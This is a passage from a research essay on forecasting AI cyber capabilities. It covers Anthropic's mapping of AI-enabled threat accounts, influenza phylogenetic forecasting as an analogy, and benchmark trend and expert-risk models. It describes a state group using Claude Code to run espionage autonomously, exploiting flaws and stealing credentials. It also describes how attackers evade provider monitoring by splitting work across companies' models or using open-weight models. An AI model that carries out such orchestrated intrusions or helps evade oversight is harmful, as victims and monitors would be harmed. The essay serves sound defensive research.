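The size of the rise also depends on where the company drew the line between low and medium risk. In the data Verizon used, fewer than 1% of attackers were at high or critical risk, so nearly all of the movement must have been from low to medium. Most accounts were low-risk in the first half of the year and medium-risk in the second, which suggests that many scores were near the boundary. A modest increase in the typical score could have moved a large share of accounts into medium risk.

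The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The correlation between the two was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An evaluator who only counts the techniques a model can perform might misjudge its risk in the same way.

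The particular techniques an attacker used mattered more. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted risk as well. This may be partly circular, because the score includes how much damage an attack did or could have done, and an attacker moving through a victim's network will rate higher than one still writing malware.

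The highest-risk attacker was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign the company disrupted in November 2025. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more, but GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100.

Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration. GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to existing open-source security-testing tools and let it carry out much of the attack. The model explored networks, exploited flaws, stole credentials and decided what to do next, with humans stepping in only at a few important moments. A new scaffold joined mostly familiar tools and techniques. This is the strongest real example of recombination changing what an attacker could do without adding much to the list of techniques.

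GTG-1002 is still only one case, and orchestration may not fully explain its score. The group was also backed by a state and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, both of which would raise its rating. To separate these causes, Anthropic would need to rate the scaffold behind every account and check whether accounts with more autonomous scaffolds did more damage, after allowing for the attacker's skill and resources. The 80% of accounts that used Claude Code scored much like those that used a chatbot, so access to an agent alone made no visible difference.

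Anthropic has been discussing with MITRE how to fill the gap in ATT&CK for attacks that AI runs autonomously. New entries would help analysts record that an attacker used an autonomous agent, but not which techniques the agent combined or in what order. Two attacks with very different plans could receive the same orchestration label. To study recombination, researchers would need the order of events in each attack as well as a list of its techniques.

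### Attacks that company logs miss

Anthropic's accounts are not a random sample of AI-assisted attackers. Like the 12,000 instances that Google DeepMind used to design its tests, they come from a company's own monitoring. Anthropic had to detect them first, and the researchers kept only those with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. Accounts with long, careless conversations were probably more likely to qualify than accounts that revealed little.

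Provider logs also leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that attackers can also divide an attack among several companies' models, so that each company sees only a part. This matters particularly for recombination, because one company might see an attacker write malware without learning that the same person used another company's model to get into the network. The two companies' records would then show two unremarkable users instead of one complete attack chain.

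The attackers who disappear from the logs may also differ from those who remain. According to the essay, more attackers are likely to leave as open-weight models improve and the safeguards on closed models become stricter. If the most capable attackers left first, Anthropic's next study could show average risk falling while the real danger grew.

Malware left on victims' machines is also evidence, and some of it shows AI changing how attackers produce code. Google's analysts discovered LAMEHUG, a malicious program that uses a language model to write new code during an attack. Verizon's report also covers VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days. If models write more malware from scratch, fewer programs will share the functions that researchers compare to build malware family trees. The techniques might still be familiar, but researchers would have to recognise them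 from what a program does, which worked poorly for grouping device malware in Cozzi's study.

There is even less evidence about AI's role in zero-days. Charrier and colleagues did not link any of the 90 zero-days of 2025 to AI, though they expected attackers to use it to find and exploit flaws faster in 2026.

The most complete records come from cases in which investigators see both how the attacker used a model and what the attack did to the victim. Google compares the logs of its Gemini models with evidence from real incidents. Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and recovered the instructions and project files for Claude Code. Such records could show which steps the attacker planned, which steps the model chose, and how the steps fitted together. But they are rare, and investigators are more likely to obtain them from attackers who protect their own systems badly.

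## Forecasts from lineages, trends and expert judgement

A forecast about AI and cyberattacks can predict how much the next model will be able to do, or which ability it will gain. The first kind is often enough for a company that only wants to know whether a threshold is near, but the proposal to organise tests by lineage requires the second. Forecasters have tried family trees, trend lines and expert judgement. Family trees have the longest record of the three, though that record comes from biology.

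### Picking next winter's influenza from a tree

Influenza changes so quickly that the vaccine needs frequent updates, and health authorities must choose its strains about nine months before the season. Researchers can later compare any forecast with the viruses that circulated.

Neher, Russell and Shraiman (2014), in *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, used nothing but the shape of the virus's family tree. They reasoned that a strain with high fitness (one that spreads better than its rivals) leaves many descendants, so the tree around it should branch densely. They measured this with a local branching index, which adds up the length of all the branches around a strain and gives less weight to the more distant ones. A stretch of branch at distance x from the strain has the weight

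e^(−x/τ)

where τ sets how far the index looks. A branch of length b that starts at the strain therefore adds τ × (1 − e^(−b/τ)). If τ is 1, a strain where four branches of length 1 meet scores 4 × 0.63 = 2.5, and a strain in the middle of an unbranched line scores 2 × 0.63 = 1.3.

For each year from 1995 to 2013, Neher and colleagues built a tree of H3N2, a common type of seasonal influenza, from samples collected between May and February. They used at most 100 samples from Asia and 100 from North America. They picked the strain with the highest index and measured its genetic distance from the following winter's viruses. The pick was informative in 16 of the 19 years and close to the best possible in about 30% of cases. Extrapolating the recent growth of each branch did much worse on average.

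In several of the poor years, including 1995 and 2002, one mutation with a large effect changed how the immune system recognised the virus. The method assumes that fitness changes in many small steps, so it can't predict such a jump. The researchers tried giving extra weight to mutations at sites known for large effects, which helped in some years, but false alarms in others cancelled the gain.

### Why the picks worked

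Seven years later, Neher co-wrote a paper that undercut the explanation for this success. In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues (2021) asked whether anyone could predict which mutations would take over. They followed individual mutations month by month through tens of thousands of dated sequences of the virus's two main surface proteins.

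One study found 120 mutations in H3N2 influenza that had risen from nothing to about 30% of the viruses. If these mutations were spreading because they helped the virus, most should have kept rising, but their average frequency stayed at 30%. Within two months, a mutation's earlier rise no longer helped predict where it would go.

A mutation's chance of eventually taking over was close to its current share of viruses. A mutation found in 30% of viruses took over about 30% of the time, as it would by luck alone. Mutations with a high branching index did no better than those with a low one. H1N1, the other type of influenza in the study, was somewhat more predictable.

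The strains with the highest branching index were still closer to future viruses than the average strain was. To find out why, Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues tested a consensus sequence, which combines the most common amino acid at each position of the protein and ignores fitness and the tree. It predicted future viruses as well as the strain with the highest index, or slightly better, and in 19 of 48 periods the two were identical. The index had mostly been finding typical strains, which tend to be closer to future viruses than unusual ones are.

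Tests built around the most common features of today's attacks might likewise stay relevant for a while, even if nobody had predicted how attacks develop. A forecast based on a lineage of techniques would have to beat this kind of consensus and the complexity measures that ordered malware versions so well.

### Predicting a change before it spreads

Both of these studies start with variants already circulating. In *Predicting the antigenic evolution of seasonal influenza viruses using phylogenetic convergence*, Turner, Pattinson and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which new change would come next, a task much closer to what the lineage proposal needs.

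They looked for changes that had appeared many times independently in different parts of a large tree. A change that helps the virus should turn up on more branches than chance would produce, because the viruses that acquire it survive long enough for someone to sample them. Their score for each change is

log₂(observed independent appearances / appearances expected without selection)

If we expect a mutation to appear 2 times by chance and it appears 8 times in the tree, its score is log₂(8/2) = 2. The score adjusts for the expected number because some kinds of mutation occur more than 50 times as often as others.

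The researchers tested the score on 14 changes that had caused a major shift in H3N2 since 1987. For each one, they ranked the possible changes at seven key positions of the protein, using only viruses from before the shift or from outside the group it produced. Twelve of the 14 ranked in the top six. The one full list they describe had 39 candidates. If the other lists were about as long, random ranking would have placed only about two of the 14 that high. Nine of the changes ranked in the top four even with data from more than a year before the new group became established.

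Hindsight made part of the test easier. Earlier researchers had identified the seven positions by studying shifts between 1968 and 2003, so the list of candidates already reflected the answers for the older shifts in the test. The later shifts are a fairer test, and the score did well on most of those too.

False alarms were common. Forty changes ranked above the ones that caused the shifts, and 28 of them never took over. Turner and colleagues suggest that many of these were workable paths that the virus happened not to take, but a forecaster would still have had to prepare for them. The same problem arose with variants of zero-days, because most of the older flaws produced no variant in the following year.

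This is the most encouraging precedent for forecasting from a lineage. It relies on repeated independent invention as well as the shape of the tree. A security researcher could look for something similar by counting how often unrelated attackers use the same pair of techniques. If one technique appears in 10% of 667 attack reports and another in 20%, about 13 reports would include both by chance. A much higher count might mean that the pair is useful, that one technique requires the other, or that the attackers all read the same article.

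### What influenza researchers have and malware researchers lack

Influenza researchers know roughly when and where each virus was collected, whereas malware researchers usually have only the date a file was first submitted. MalTree has an average of 193 samples for each of its 538 families, while Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues had about 45,000 sequences of a single H3N2 protein. Amalan and colleagues used their dates to check the order of past samples, not to forecast new ones.

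Counting samples is also a poor way to measure a malware family's success, because a malware author can produce thousands of files automatically without infecting anyone. An influenza strain with many descendants, by contrast, has infected many people. The 4,000 samples of the Allaple worm may represent only six real versions, but a branching index would still give it a very high score.

Even with perfect counts, forecasting would require a theory of what makes malware succeed. Neher and colleagues could assume that the virus was under constant pressure to change and that a strain passes most of its fitness to its descendants. Malware, however, spreads or dies out because of events outside its code, such as a source code leak, a patch or an arrest. Turner and colleagues could estimate how often each mutation would appear if it gave no advantage, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how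 often attackers would try a given technique if it brought them no benefit.

Influenza viruses also all have the same proteins with the same positions, so researchers can list all possible single changes and rank them. There is no such list for attack techniques, and a catalogue like ATT&CK contains only techniques that someone has already reported.

The fixed parts also make recombination easier to handle. An influenza A virus carries its genes on eight segments, and two viruses that infect the same cell can swap them. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (2024) explains that researchers usually build one tree for each segment and compare the trees. If a virus's segments sit in different places in their trees, at least one of them probably came from another virus.

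Malware researchers could apply this idea by building a separate tree for each component. Mirai should sit next to Bashlite in a tree of scanners but further from it in a tree of attack functions. That difference would reveal borrowing that a single tree of whole programs hides. This would be harder than with influenza because malware has no standard set of components, and some programs have no scanner.

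Even if malware records were as good as influenza records, a forecast of this kind would still predict only what attackers will do. It would help predict what an AI model can do only if models gain abilities in a related order.

### A family tree of models

Researchers can also build a family tree of the AI models themselves. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, did this for 111 open models and 45 closed ones, using only the text that the models produced. They gave every model the same 128 fragments of text and collected 32 continuations of each. Two models are similar if they tend to continue the same fragments in the same way:

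S(A, B) = Σ A(t) × B(t) / √(Σ A(t)² × Σ B(t)²)

A(t) is the share of model A's continuations of a fragment that begin with t, and B(t) is the same share for model B. The sums run over all fragments and all beginnings. If model A continues a fragment with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20%, while model B uses "the" 60% of the time and "a" 40%, their similarity on that fragment is 0.94. Yax and colleagues used −log S as the distance and built the tree with Neighbor-Joining, which Amalan and colleagues also used for malware.

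The tree mostly grouped models by developer and version. For five models whose descent from Mistral 7B is public, it matched their true history when the fragments came from mathematical texts. With fragments of computer code, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

The researchers then used the similarities to predict the open models' scores on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning. To make this harder, they left out one family of models at a time and predicted its scores from the others. On average, the predictions explained about 48% of the differences in scores between models. This is a good result for a method that needs so few resources, but none of the six tests involved cybersecurity.

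PhyloLM also needs a model that already exists, because someone has to collect its continuations. It can estimate a test score that nobody has measured yet, but it doesn't forecast the next model. Evaluators could use it to choose which of the many modified versions of an open-weight model to test first. Its lineage is of models, so it contains no information about how one attack technique led to another.

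### Trends in the length of tasks

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a past trend. AISI does not present its trend in models' time horizons as a prediction, but its estimates show how accurate such a forecast would have been. AISI estimates how long each of its capture-the-flag tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The figure applies only to similar tasks and to a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

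In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The difference is larger than it may sound. Starting from 16 minutes, the two rates give:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Anyone who planned around the November estimate would have underestimated progress within three months, and switching to the February estimate would soon have led to the same mistake. Two models later succeeded on Zero Energy, which also suggests that progress did not slow.

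The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The trend fit past data well and agreed with independent data, but it still missed the next two models.

The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite cannot measure a horizon much beyond that. The token limit probably makes the trend understate how quickly models are improving for an attacker who can pay for longer attempts, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

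A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. A four-hour task in reverse engineering counts the same as a four-hour task in attacking websites, so the trend can't indicate which of the two a model will manage first. AISI also warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

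### Forecasting the score on one benchmark

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes a forecast with dates and numbers that others can check. One of its three targets is Cybench, a set of about 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions.

They made the forecast in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the release dates of leading models and their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

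score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

The curve rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. For one forecast, the researchers fitted a and b only to the results of 17 models they had tested themselves with a simple scaffold. For a second, they added results from public leaderboards, where other teams had used better scaffolds.

Before using this method, Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on older data from 38 models and six general benchmarks. Forecasting through the Elo rating gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from release dates. One method did slightly better, but it needed benchmark scores that many leading models lack. Some of these trial forecasts covered only two months, so they are weak evidence of how accurate longer forecasts would be.

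| Forecast for Cybench | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Date of reaching 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The December date has a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

The early evidence was consistent with the forecast. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite a score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they treated as the state of the art in October 2025. That score matches the lower forecast three months early. But Anthropic had tested the model on only 37 tasks, and if it had failed the other five in the current set, its score would be 48%. The scaffolds also differed, so a gap of a few points means little.

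The forecast of 90% by December 2026 may well have been too cautious. AISI's own capture-the-flag suite, which tests similar skills, was close to saturated by May. Pimpale and colleagues expected to underestimate progress because they had fitted their curves mostly to models built before developers began training for lengthy reasoning.

The method reduces each model to a single number for general ability. This is reasonable for total scores, since earlier research found that one such number accounts for about 80% of the variation across general benchmarks. But two models with the same number get the same forecast, even if one is good at cryptography and the other at attacking websites. Pimpale and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by David Owen, who found that total scores were predictable but scores on individual tasks were not. If this also holds for security tasks, forecasters have succeeded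 mainly at predicting total scores, which the lineage proposal does not try to forecast.

### Turning benchmark scores into risk

Benchmark scores don't show how much damage attackers could do. Murray and colleagues, many of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, asked experts to make that connection. They built nine models of attacks, from simple phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each one estimates the yearly damage as

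number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $100,000 of damage with each success. The expected damage is $5 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 15 and the chance of success to 8%, the expected damage more than doubles to $12 million, though neither change alone would double it.

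Murray and colleagues estimated each attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps based on ATT&CK's tactics. For each step, experts estimated the chance of success given that the previous step had worked and that the attacker's AI could solve a particular benchmark task. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance of success for the whole attack. Conditioning each estimate on the previous step avoids some of the problems with treating steps as independent.

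Nine human experts did this for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then gave new estimates. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, so repeating the exercise for all nine scenarios would have taken a great deal of work. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

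The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step succeeds differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average. The gap was much larger for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these factors, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. At least one group must be badly wrong, but the one scenario they both assessed cannot show which.

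The AI models of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce it in the other two. Some of this reduction was probably an artefact, because the original estimates allowed for a small chance of very large losses and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges, which lowered the average.

Murray and colleagues state that their results "should not be interpreted as a forecast". The results would also be difficult to check, because researchers would need to know how much damage attackers would have caused without AI, and many victims never report attacks. Expert judgement of this kind therefore has no track record to compare with those of influenza trees or benchmark trends.

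The experts estimated that AI would help most with three tactics: getting into a system, running malicious code on it, and causing the final damage. But they were asked how much an AI would help if it could already solve a certain task, not which tasks models would solve next. The researchers also exclude entirely new kinds of attack, which they think would need a different method.

The human experts' discussion is more useful here than their numbers. They expected AI to be of little benefit for getting into a system until it could exploit the right kind of flaws, when the benefit would jump suddenly. Some thought a web server task might matter more than tasks ranked as harder. They also suggested that models' skills had become less closely linked. Older models good at programming were usually good at negotiating too, but newer training methods can improve programming without improving negotiation.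 If they are right, a single number for general ability will become a worse guide to particular skills.

### Whether models gain skills in order

Murray and colleagues tried to order their benchmark tasks by difficulty so that they could describe a model by the hardest task it solves. Their attempt provides some direct evidence on whether models gain skills in a stable order.

They ranked 47 tasks from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards, from easiest to hardest. The best agent they knew of, which used OpenAI's o3, had found five of the flaws when allowed three attempts at each. Those five were ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, whereas they would have been ranked 1 to 5 if the agent had learned the tasks in order of difficulty.

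The average rank of these five tasks is 22.6, and five tasks drawn at random would average 24, so the ranking barely helped predict which flaws this agent would find. To fit the agent into their risk model, Murray and colleagues added up the five ranks and treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had solved only two of those.

Grouping the tasks by kind doesn't obviously work better. Four tasks have path traversal in their names, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The agent found one of these flaws and missed three, including one in the easier half of the ranking. It found none of the seven flaws with denial of service in their names, but with only five successes in total, this would happen by chance about 43% of the time.

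The results on Cybench point the other way. They sort tasks by how long the fastest human team took:

| Fastest human team | Share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved |
|---|---|
| Under 21 minutes | About 99% |
| 21 to 90 minutes | 50% |
| Over 90 minutes | 14% |

Here, difficulty for humans predicted difficulty for the model well, at least across broad groups of tasks. Within the middle group, human difficulty is not enough to predict which half of the tasks the model will solve.

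One likely reason for the disagreement is the quality of the rankings. Cybench has times from real competitions, while Murray and colleagues ranked the BountyBench tasks with the help of a language model, and a human expert checked only some of them. The kind of task may also matter, because flaws in real software may be harder for people and models to rank than puzzles designed to be solvable. Cybench consists of such puzzles, while BountyBench uses real software. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite also uses real software, and its difficulty ratings were of little help in predicting what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

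Neither result shows that different models gain skills in the same order, because each comes from one model at one time. If the order were stable, almost every model that can solve a harder task could also solve the easier ones. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on Cybench with the same scaffold, so their task-by-task results would be a good place to look for exceptions.

A lineage would be worth building only if it explained results that difficulty doesn't predict, such as why an agent finds flaw number 41 but misses number 1. To test this, researchers would have to compare pairs of equally difficult techniques, some closely related and some not, and see whether a model that gains one technique is more likely to gain the other soon afterwards when the two are related.
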